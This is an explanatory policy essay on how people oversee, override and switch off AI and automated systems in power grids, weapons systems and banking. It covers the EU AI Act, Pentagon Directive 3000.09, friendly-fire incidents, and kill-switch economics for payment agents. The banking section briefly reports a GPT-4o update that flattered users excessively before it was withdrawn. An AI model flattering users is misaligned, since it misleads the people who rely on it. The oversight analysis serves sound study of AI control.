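AI played no reported part in any of these three events. In most control rooms it still only advises operators; Swissgrid's autopilot is the main exception. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes typical uses at industrial sites. Predictive models detect early signs of equipment failure, forecast maintenance and recommend actions to operators. Some modern local controllers run small trained models that balance load or keep a process in a known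 safe state. Language models are mostly used in the business offices, on data exported from the control systems.

RTE, the French transmission operator, has run competitions in which AI agents operate a simulated grid, rerouting power to relieve overloaded lines. In the 2021 edition, agents also had to warn a human operator in advance when they had low confidence in their own actions. Each warning used up part of a limited attention budget, so an agent couldn't protect its score by warning constantly. This is a sensible way to train a control room assistant, because an operator who gets too many alerts may miss an important one. The organisers, led by RTE's Antoine Marot, expected people to stay in charge for the foreseeable future.

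### What Europe will require, and when

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running certain critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. Article 14 requires the developer of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate to the case, they must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when it misbehaves;
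- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that the company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An engineer who has to ask permission before pressing stop would probably lack that authority. But the Act doesn't say how quickly an override has to work. In an event as fast as the Iberian collapse, "effective" oversight would have to come mostly from limits built into the system, which Article 14 also allows.

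These rules do not bind grid companies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company could therefore install an AI adviser in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting Article 14. The exemption also gives the company a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the system safer.

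The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the regulation's introduction, tools meant solely for optimising performance or for automation have no safety function. A program that finds the cheapest way to run a grid may still qualify under the second half of the definition if its failure could black out a hospital. Regulators will have to decide which optimisation tools count as safety components, and a developer that wants to avoid the rules has an incentive to describe its product as an optimiser.

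### Guidance for operators now

Until then, operators have the advice that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published with eight partner agencies in December 2025. It covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of this equipment unless a human is in the loop, because trouble can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI does change how equipment behaves, they suggest using thresholds or independent sensor readings to bring in a person. They also advise operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before they return to conventional automation or manual control.

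Like Bainbridge, the agencies also warn that manual skills fade. They advise operators to send data out to the AI instead of giving it a permanent connection into the control network, and to log its actions under a separate identity so that investigators can tell them from a person's. The guidance is voluntary and broad enough to cover a dam or a sewage works, so it gives no figures for a grid.

Sharma and Pursiainen call their 2026 scheme of graded oversight "bounded autonomy". At its most automated end, AI may act alone against a fast cascading failure, but only if the system's design and safeguards make this safe. Greater autonomy also requires that people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time.

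These conditions conflict in the fastest cases. If staff could take back control in time, they would not need the AI to act alone. In Spain, a one-minute handover would have begun while the voltage was climbing and ended after the first generators had gone offline. One possible solution, from an international technical report cited by Sharma and Pursiainen, is to surround AI-controlled equipment with safety devices that don't use AI.

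### Whether AI should cut customers off by itself

Relays already black out homes without human approval, so it may seem inconsistent to forbid AI from doing the same. AI could also choose better which circuits to cut. A relay cuts its whole circuit even if solar panels there are sending power to the grid, and losing that power makes a shortage worse. Power Magazine notes that the Iberian panel wants load shedding to take account of such generation. In Texas, software with data on which circuits fed gas facilities, and how long each district had been without power, could have protected the fuel supply and shared the outages more fairly.

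But people are willing to trust the relay because it is simple. Planners publish the frequencies and percentages, engineers can test each device, and a relay needs no network connection. It acts on a physical measurement that rarely reaches the trigger unless the grid is in trouble. An AI that judges whether an emergency exists has far more chances to be wrong. If it made that judgement once a second, or about 31.5 million times a year, a rate of one false alarm in every ten million would black out customers for no reason about three times a year.

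Relays also trip when they shouldn't, as the one in Ohio did, but engineers could work out why it had tripped and change the settings on others like it. A fault in a central AI could cut power to a whole region at once, and so could an attacker who took control of it.

The three events offer little support for giving AI this authority. FirstEnergy needed working alarms, Texas operators ordered their cuts in time, and Spain needed reactors that switched automatically. The best use for AI is choosing whom to cut. It could propose a list of circuits every hour, leaving out those that serve hospitals or gas facilities or that currently send solar power to the grid. An engineer would approve the list, and relays or operators would still trigger any load shedding. A bad list would black out the wrong district in an emergency, which is serious, but it could not start a blackout when the grid was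 running normally.

Somebody would still have to tell the software how to choose which districts to cut off. If it only minimised the economic cost of an outage, it would tend to cut off the same poor neighbourhoods every time, because businesses and wealthier households lose more money when the power fails. A published rule could prevent that by requiring the software to rotate outages and by limiting how long any home goes without power while others have it.

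## Who can stop a weapon or a targeting system

An engineer who cuts off the wrong district can usually reconnect it within hours, but a missile strike cannot be reversed. Armed forces therefore settle much of the authority over a weapon before anyone fires it, and the person at the console works within decisions that other people made hours, months or years earlier.

### How permission to fire is passed down

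| Level | What it decides | How it can stop an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaders | Whether to use force, and against whom | Withdraw permission, usually too slowly to affect a shot already under way |
| Senior commanders | Rules of engagement: when, where and at what a force may fire | Tighten the rules or order a ceasefire |
| Ship or unit commander | Whether to engage, and in which mode the weapon runs | Refuse, or take the weapon out of automatic mode |
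| Operator | When to fire within those orders | Hold fire, or abort in flight if the weapon allows it |
| Weapon settings | Target type, area, time, what to do if contact is lost | End the attack when it passes a limit |

American air defence units get part of their authority to fire from one of three settings. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, including unidentified aircraft. A "cease fire" order stops crews from firing but lets missiles already in the air continue, while "hold fire" also requires crews to destroy those missiles if they can.

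The US Navy often uses "command by negation", in which a captain announces an intention and goes ahead unless a superior objects, so the superior is on the loop. American commanders also always have the right and duty to defend their own units, so a crew that believes it is under attack doesn't have to wait for permission.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

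The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded a climbing aircraft that was transmitting a civilian code. The crew told Rogers that it was an F-14 fighter and, near the end, that it was descending towards them. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. An operator had probably left the identification equipment aimed at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft's code. The large displays did not show altitude and the smaller ones showed it only as a number, so the crew had to compare successive readings during a gun battle to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how they read the data.

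Rogers and his superiors could each have stopped the attack. He told them he would fire if the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, and they agreed but told him to warn it first. Most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. His superiors knew only what the ship had told them, so their consent was not an independent check. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, later wrote that he had judged the aircraft to be no threat, but he did not intervene.

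Rogers kept his command. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy had removed the ship's captain for failing to defend it. Captains in the Gulf had good reason to think that holding fire was a greater risk to their ships and careers than firing.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence crews believed their system when it was wrong, whereas the Vincennes crew had misread a system that had the right data.

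On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The jet did not answer the battery's identification query, probably because of a power fault. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and thought a missile was heading for them. Britain's board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that training had not prepared the crew to spot false alarms. The battery also lacked the communications that would have given the crew a wider picture. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as the jet changed course.

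On 2 April another Patriot unit killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system misclassified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the sequence in his book *Army of None*. The launchers were on standby. An officer ordered the crew to make them ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was available.

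The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That might suit a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi missiles in the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, an error rate that looks excellent in testing, crews would have faced about four false missiles along with the nine real ones. Nearly a third of their targets would have been friendly aircraft.

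### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than any tank of a given model.

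Many people, including some in the Pentagon, have believed that the directive bans autonomous weapons. It doesn't, as Lawfare explains, though it does require some of them to pass an extra review. For both kinds of weapon, the main requirements are these:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- The weapon must complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended.
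- If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.
- Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and be able to see the system's status.
- Testing must be realistic and cover an enemy that adapts.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes an American government paper that calls "appropriate" "a flexible term" whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. It also explains that human judgment need not mean manual control. A commander who decides when, where and why to switch on an autonomous weapon may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody approves the individual shots.

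The directive also requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive doesn't give any. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a weapon that attacks the wrong target one time in 1,000 would pass.

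Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
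- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The second and third exemptions apply only to weapons aimed at "materiel", meaning equipment and not people. They make sense for a system that shoots at missiles, but their safety depends on how accurately the system classifies its targets. The Tornado's two crew members died because software had classified their aircraft as a missile.

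The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". For years outsiders knew little about how this worked in practice. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since required notice of every waiver and, until the end of 2029, a yearly report on which lethal autonomous weapons the military has approved and deployed. This is an improvement, though the public may not see the reports.

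### When the link is lost

An order to stop a drone works only if it reaches the drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, describes the link to an operator as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts it, most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course. Designers and commanders therefore have to choose before launch what the weapon will do next:

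| If contact is lost, the weapon | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Holds or circles | The operator may regain contact | It runs out of fuel, or the enemy shoots it down |
| Returns to base | The force keeps the drone | False navigation signals lead it astray, or its own side mistakes it for an attacker |
| Lands or destroys itself | It attacks nobody by choice | It falls on someone, or the enemy recovers it |
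| Continues to a target a person chose | Jamming can't save the target | Nobody can call it off if a bus pulls up |
| Searches for a target itself | It can still hit a target that has moved | The machine picks the target and nobody can correct it |

Even a drone's simple return flight can go wrong. In September 2009, American controllers lost contact with a Reaper over Afghanistan, and a US fighter shot it down before it could leave the country's airspace. The fighter was, in effect, an independent override, but a force that launches hundreds of cheap drones can't send a jet after each one.

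Under the 2012 directive, if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could not pick targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 version dropped this explicit rule. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies it, but a developer can now seek approval for a drone that switches to autonomous mode when the enemy jams it. Since jamming is common, that backup mode could become the normal one in combat.

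Limits on time and area matter most in this situation because they can end an attack without a message from an operator. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour can get up to 17 kilometres away in ten minutes and 200 kilometres away in two hours, which makes the area it could reach 144 times as large. A commander can check the smaller area for schools and friendly troops much more thoroughly than the larger one.

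### Whether targeting software is a weapon

The directive defines its terms with explosive weapons in mind, and its rules exclude systems that are not weapon systems. Software that helps a weapon find targets, or ranks targets for an operator, can be part of a semi-autonomous weapon. It is less clear how the directive treats a headquarters program such as Maven, which recommends targets for many different weapons.

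In their CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the lethal decision is moving from the drone to the software that directs it. They want the definition to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or commands one. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also favours updating the definitions without starting again.

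The CSIS proposal would close a gap, but the size of that gap depends on which of the paper's wordings the Pentagon adopted. The proposed definition requires the software to engage targets by itself, so it would not cover a program that recommends striking a building and waits for an officer to approve it. Elsewhere the paper would include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would cover such a program and possibly much logistics software as well. The narrower wording would have left the recommendation to strike the school in Minab outside the review. A better test might be whether a wrong output could lead to an attack on the wrong target before anyone checked it independently.

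### The American rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which orders agencies to speed up their use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable. It defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed", but does not specify who must be able to act or how quickly.

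Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter a week after the memorandum that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary could trick a poorly tested weapon into killing civilians in a country that hosts American forces, and that country might then close its bases or airspace to them.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official responded to such worries by saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this. Under its definition, an autonomous weapon has a human on the loop or out of the loop, in the usual terms. If the official was describing what the military does in practice, the Pentagon could write that practice into the new version.

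Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less concerned about a rewrite because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should legislate the human role in decisions to use force. The department can change its own directives without a vote.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to do part of this in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the senior review into law and set testing requirements. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its attack and take manual control. The military would keep records of how the system chose its targets, and a central file of failures and near misses. The draft also encourages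 the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons.

These provisions are more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the draft repeats without defining. But they set no minimum time for a person to intervene. The independent testing office would have more to check, yet the Pentagon had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The House Armed Services Committee's draft lists a separate section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The two chambers must agree on one text before any of this becomes law.

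Hegseth is reorganising the forces that will use these weapons. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would both buy and use weapons, so that troops and engineers could adapt drones quickly. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the command's start date and 7 January as the deadline for sending the president a nominee to lead it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would permit a command of this kind. If Congress does not pass legislation, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

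Ukraine's experience supports the case for fast adaptation, since new jamming can defeat a drone that worked a month earlier. But the directive requires a new senior review when changes to the algorithms, targets or surroundings take an autonomous weapon outside what officials approved. A command that updates its drones every few weeks will repeatedly trigger that review. The command would also both buy and use the weapons, so the people who check them should work for somebody else, just as a bank's risk managers work independently of its traders.

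### The talks at the United Nations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a formal group of government experts took over the work in 2017. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. About 30 countries and 165 campaign groups have called for a preemptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States opposes a ban and argues that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and less risky for civilians.

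In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement in favour of "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Australia was not among them. Britain uses both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control", the second achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". These phrases can lead to different rules. A drone that chooses its own target after losing contact would not meet the standard if control means that a person can intervene in each attack, but it may do so if appropriate judgment is enough and a commander chose the area and the type of target.

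The experts' mandate ran to the end of 2026, with a conference of the convention's members scheduled for November. The talks have not produced a treaty. For now the countries that build these weapons are bound by the general law of war and whatever rules they set themselves.

### Which weapons leave time for a person

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised American directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons. Its case for tighter human control is that a person can weigh the value of a target against civilian lives, notice someone surrendering, and answer for the decision. Defenders of autonomy reply that some attacks arrive too fast for anyone to do those things. The time available is roughly the distance at which the defender detects a threat, divided by its speed. With illustrative figures:

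| Threat | Speed | Detected at | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic anti-ship missile | 300 m/s | 27 km | 90 seconds |
| Supersonic anti-ship missile | 900 m/s | 27 km | 30 seconds |
| One slow attack drone | 50 m/s | 10 km | 200 seconds |
| Fifty slow attack drones together | 50 m/s | 10 km | 4 seconds per drone |

A ship's crew has to fire early enough for the interceptor to reach its target. Against a supersonic missile, requiring human approval for each shot could lose the ship. It is more sensible for the captain to decide when to turn on automatic mode, and for somebody to turn it off afterwards. Automatic fire also puts few people at risk, because the missile has nobody aboard and civilians are seldom close to a ship at sea.

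Slow drones leave officers short of time because there are so many of them. CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities in October 2025, nearly 24 for every missile. An officer can't approve 50 interceptions one by one in 200 seconds, but could approve them all at once for one stretch of sky over the next few minutes, after checking that no friendly aircraft are there.

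That check matters more in the United States. In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of a memo meant to speed up the purchase and use of anti-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Around a base near a busy airport, harmless aircraft vastly outnumber hostile drones, just as friendly jets outnumbered Iraqi missiles in 2003. Crews there would need a human decision, or a very reliable way to identify aircraft, before firing at anything large enough to carry a person.

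The main argument for attack drones that choose their own targets is that they can keep working when jamming cuts the link to their operators, as War on the Rocks observes of the war in Ukraine. The argument is strongest for short flights over a front line that civilians have left, against distinctive targets such as tanks or active radars. It is much weaker in a town, where a van may carry soldiers or a family and the drone cannot check with an operator before striking.

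Planned strikes on buildings leave people the most time to intervene. The wall between the Minab school and the naval base had stood for about a decade, so the target did not require a decision in seconds. The attacker set the pace by planning to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day, and a commander who sets such a pace can also slow it.

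## What keeps the service running when the AI is switched off

Switching off the software that releases a bank's payments can leave thousands of people without their wages, whereas calling off a planned air strike usually causes little more than a delay. In February 2026, some members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, an advisory group of banks and technology firms, asked whether a kill switch that shut down one system might also impede payments across the financial system.

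### Whether to stop or carry on

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to check and release outgoing payments. After an update, staff suspect that the agent is sending some of the money to the wrong accounts, and they need t hours to find out. Let p be the probability that the agent is faulty, F the loss per hour if it is faulty and keeps running, and O the loss per hour while payments are stopped. The expected losses are

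keep running: p × F × t

stop: O × t

Stopping is cheaper when p is greater than O / F. If F is £600,000 and O is £150,000, the break-even probability is 25%. For a check that takes four hours, the comparison looks like this:

| Probability that the agent is faulty | Expected loss if it keeps running | Loss if the bank stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £240,000 | £600,000 |
| 25% | £600,000 | £600,000 |
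| 40% | £960,000 | £600,000 |

The hours cancel out only because both losses grow at a steady rate. In real outages, the hourly loss tends to rise as the outage goes on. Customers who can't pay at ten in the morning try again at eleven, but by evening some house sales have collapsed. If an outage of t hours costs £50,000 × t² in total, the break-even probability becomes t / 12. A one-hour stop is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 8%, while for an eight-hour stop the chance must be above 67%. Staff can justify a short precautionary stop on fairly weak evidence, as long as they know they can restart quickly.

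A good fallback lowers the break-even probability. If the bank can switch to fixed rules that cost £30,000 an hour in extra fraud and delays, O falls from £150,000 to £30,000 and the break-even probability falls from 25% to 5%. A duty manager who thinks there is a 15% chance of a fault should then stop the agent, but should leave it running if the bank has no fixed rules to switch to.

As with the fraud threshold, O and F should include other people's losses. A bank that counts only its own losses will stop payments too readily, or keep making them for too long if the misdirected money belongs to customers who never get it back.

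### Stopping less than everything

Banks have several options short of a full shutdown. Roughly from cheapest to most expensive, they are:

| Option | What keeps running | When it doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Partial shutdown | Everything except the affected payments | Staff can't tell which payments are affected |
| Reduced permissions | The agent prepares payments and people release them | There are too many payments to check |
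| Earlier model | The full service | The fault is in the data, or the old model is gone |
| Fixed rules | Most ordinary payments | The rules are out of date |
| Manual work | A small share of payments | Too few trained staff remain |
| Another firm takes over | Basic functions, such as cash withdrawals | It lacks the customers' records, or has the same fault |

If the agent is misdirecting only payments abroad, and these make up 5% of the total, stopping them alone might cost £7,500 an hour, compared with £150,000 for stopping all payments. But engineers have to build separate switches for different types of payment beforehand, and in the first few minutes nobody may know where the fault is.

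Going back to an earlier model can make a failure worse. Knight Capital increased its losses by removing new code from the servers where that code was working. Fixed rules need upkeep, because a set that the bank last revised when it bought the AI won't catch frauds invented since. The bank can check for this by running the rules alongside the AI every day, without acting on their results, and comparing the two.

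When a bank's computers don't respond, Visa or Mastercard can approve purchases on its behalf, within limits the bank set earlier. Some customers will spend money they don't have, and the bank accepts the resulting losses to keep its cards working.

The Bank of England's minutes of the AI Consortium's June meeting record a proposal for handling AI failures in four steps: identify the type of failure, detect it through observable signals, find the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply controls chosen in advance to contain it. When a failure is fast and the fallback has little downside, containment should come first, as in the earlier fraud example.

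Staff also have to deal with whatever the agent left unfinished. It may have taken money from one account without paying it into another, and if staff rerun its list of payments, some people will be paid twice. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) describes the goal as "trusted recovery", which means restoring a service with confidence in its identities, systems, data and transaction records. For payments, that requires a log of what the agent has completed, stored outside the agent.

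### How long a bank may be down

British rules require banks and insurers to list their important business services and set a limit on disruption, called an impact tolerance, for each one. The Prudential Regulation Authority requires every tolerance to include a time limit, such as 24 hours or the end of the day, and firms can add a number or value of transactions. Firms set the tolerance at the point where further disruption would threaten their own safety and soundness or, for larger firms, the stability of the UK financial system.

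The Financial Conduct Authority requires a separate tolerance for disruption, based on harm to customers and markets. In one of the Prudential Regulation Authority's examples, a firm that holds securities for investors judges that six hours of disruption would harm its customers and that eight would endanger the firm. The firm can concentrate on meeting the six-hour limit.

When firms set a tolerance, they must assume that the disruption has happened, whatever its cause and however unlikely it is. The limit applies to each disruption separately, so a bank with a 24-hour tolerance could lose a service for 20 hours every month without exceeding it.

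The board approves the tolerances and reviews them regularly, and the executive in charge of operations is responsible for meeting them. Firms test against "severe but plausible" scenarios, on paper, in simulations or on live systems. They should include some scenarios in which they expect to exceed the tolerance. The board then has to decide whether exceeding it in those scenarios is acceptable and explain its reasoning to supervisors.

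The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank that exceeds its tolerance to correct the weakness promptly, but the bank does not face an automatic fine. The regulator accepts that some events, such as the loss of power or telecommunications, may cause a reasonable plan to fail, but it does not accept a supplier's failure as an excuse. Regulators can also punish poor preparation under their general rules, as in 2022, when they fined TSB £48.65 million over its failed move to a new IT platform.

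A service that keeps running with unreliable data counts as outside its tolerance, so a bank can't stay within tolerance by leaving a corrupted AI payment agent switched on. The Prudential Regulation Authority also accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, and says a tolerance shouldn't force a firm into inappropriate actions. A bank may therefore suspend payments for longer than its tolerance allows if it has good reason to distrust its records.

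Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reported good progress, but recognised that many firms would find staying within them "a complex challenge" in a severe cyber attack or a major supplier outage. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also expects the financial system as a whole to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due. When it explained its approach in 2024, it had set no such expectation for any other service.

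The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep continuity plans for critical functions and test them at least once a year. Firms must also report major incidents and plan how they would leave a critical supplier. If a firm restores backup data on its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the original ones. Both DORA and the British rules require the service to survive but leave the firm to work out how. Neither specifically requires a fallback for an AI model.

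### When the fallback has the same supplier

Suppose a bank buys AI from two suppliers, each down 0.1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as outages at a data centre they both use, that rises to about 53 minutes a year, 100 times as long.

The Dubai Financial Services Authority's paper warns that a varied list of direct suppliers can conceal reliance on the same infrastructure, models and identity services. A bank might buy its fraud tool from one company and its customer service agent from another, and find out during an outage that both depend on the same language model. The AI Consortium's members surveyed their own professional contacts and found supplier concentration mainly in models and computing power, where there were few alternatives.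 The sample was small and informal, but the finding is consistent with industry complaints about bargaining power.

A supplier can also change a model while it is in use. The Consortium's members said in February that firms had limited control over updates, which often came at short notice. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and began withdrawing it three days later. A similar change to a payment agent could alter which transactions it approves before the bank has tested the new version. Banks can negotiate for notice and for continued access to the old version, and can rerun a fixed set of test cases every day to detect unannounced changes. They could also keep a model with downloadable weights on their own computers. It would probably be less capable than the best hosted models, but the supplier could not change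 the bank's copy.

Defensive shutdowns can make a shared problem worse. A bank that disconnects from a suspect supplier protects itself, but if 30 banks do so on the same morning, customers everywhere may lose services, and all 30 will want help at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that in a severe cyber event suppliers may be unable to support all their affected clients at the same time.

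Britain now supervises some of these suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could disrupt many financial firms. In April, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the government for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the scheme by the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four, with oversight starting on 13 July. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November.

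Designated companies must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. They must also run resilience tests and assess themselves regularly, according to Tech Monitor. But the oversight covers only specific services, and none of the nine mainly develops AI models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The EU has designated 19 suppliers under DORA, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. Supervision may make a shared supplier fail less often, but a bank still needs a second supplier or a way to operate without one.

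### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software. The file made the software check a 21st item of data when there were only 20, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages for insurers, estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

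The faulty CrowdStrike update is one of the largest tests of fallbacks so far, although AI did not cause the fault. CrowdStrike withdrew the file, which protected machines that hadn't yet received it. Many of the others crashed at every restart before they could download the correction, so staff had to start them in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. Encrypted machines also needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some companies had stored their keys on computers that had crashed too. Ten days after the update, CrowdStrike said that about 99% of its Windows installations were working again.

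Many customers had set CrowdStrike's software to stay a version or two behind so that others would discover any faults first. This didn't help, because the setting covered only the main program, not the small files that CrowdStrike sent out between versions. CrowdStrike had also sent the faulty file to everyone at once instead of starting with a small group. A bank could make the same mistake with AI if it fixed the version of its model but let the supplier change the model's instructions, filters or search tools.

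Fallbacks elsewhere gave mixed results:

- The London Stock Exchange kept trading, although its service for company announcements went down for a time.
- Many doctors' surgeries in England lost their electronic records and worked on paper, which was slower.
- Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at about $500 million.

Once Delta's crew-scheduling software was running again, it could not catch up with the backlog of changes. A bank estimating the cost of an outage should therefore include the time it takes to clear the backlog.

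The Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* lists the CrowdStrike outage alongside an outage at Swift, the international messaging service for banks, that affected wholesale payments in Britain the same month. More such failures are likely because AI is finding software flaws faster, so firms will have to install fixes more often and with less time to test them. The Financial Stability Report predicts that this will increase errors and the risk of disruption even if defenders stay ahead of attackers.

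### Separate systems, bare metal and borrowed banks

In her June speech, Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, asked whether regulated firms need stronger ways to recover their core systems. She raised three possibilities but did not propose a rule.

One option was for key firms to have completely separate systems to switch to. The Bank of England's experience suggests why the separation needs to be complete. On 20 October 2014 a software fault stopped its high-value payment system for more than nine hours. Moving to the second data centre would not have helped, because it ran the same software. The Bank also had a simpler backup on different technology, supplied by Swift, but staff decided to repair the main system instead. They processed the day's payments by keeping it open into the evening.

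Breeden also asked whether firms should be able to rebuild core systems quickly from "bare metal". Engineers would start with empty computers, reinstall everything and load data from backups that the fault or attacker could not have reached. The shipping company Maersk had to do this after malware wiped out its network in June 2017. It reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, which would be far too slow for a bank that has to restore payments by the end of the day. Maersk also needed an intact copy of the data that controlled access to its network. It found one by luck in Ghana, where a power cut had taken a server offline before the malware arrived.

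The remaining idea was for one institution to take over another's basic functions, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme. Ukraine's central bank and commercial banks launched it in December 2022, when Russian attacks were causing long blackouts. More than 1,000 branches with generators and backup communications stayed open, and customers of other banks could withdraw cash there. The programme was built for power cuts. If a bank's account records were corrupted, staff at other banks' branches would not know how much money that bank's customers had.

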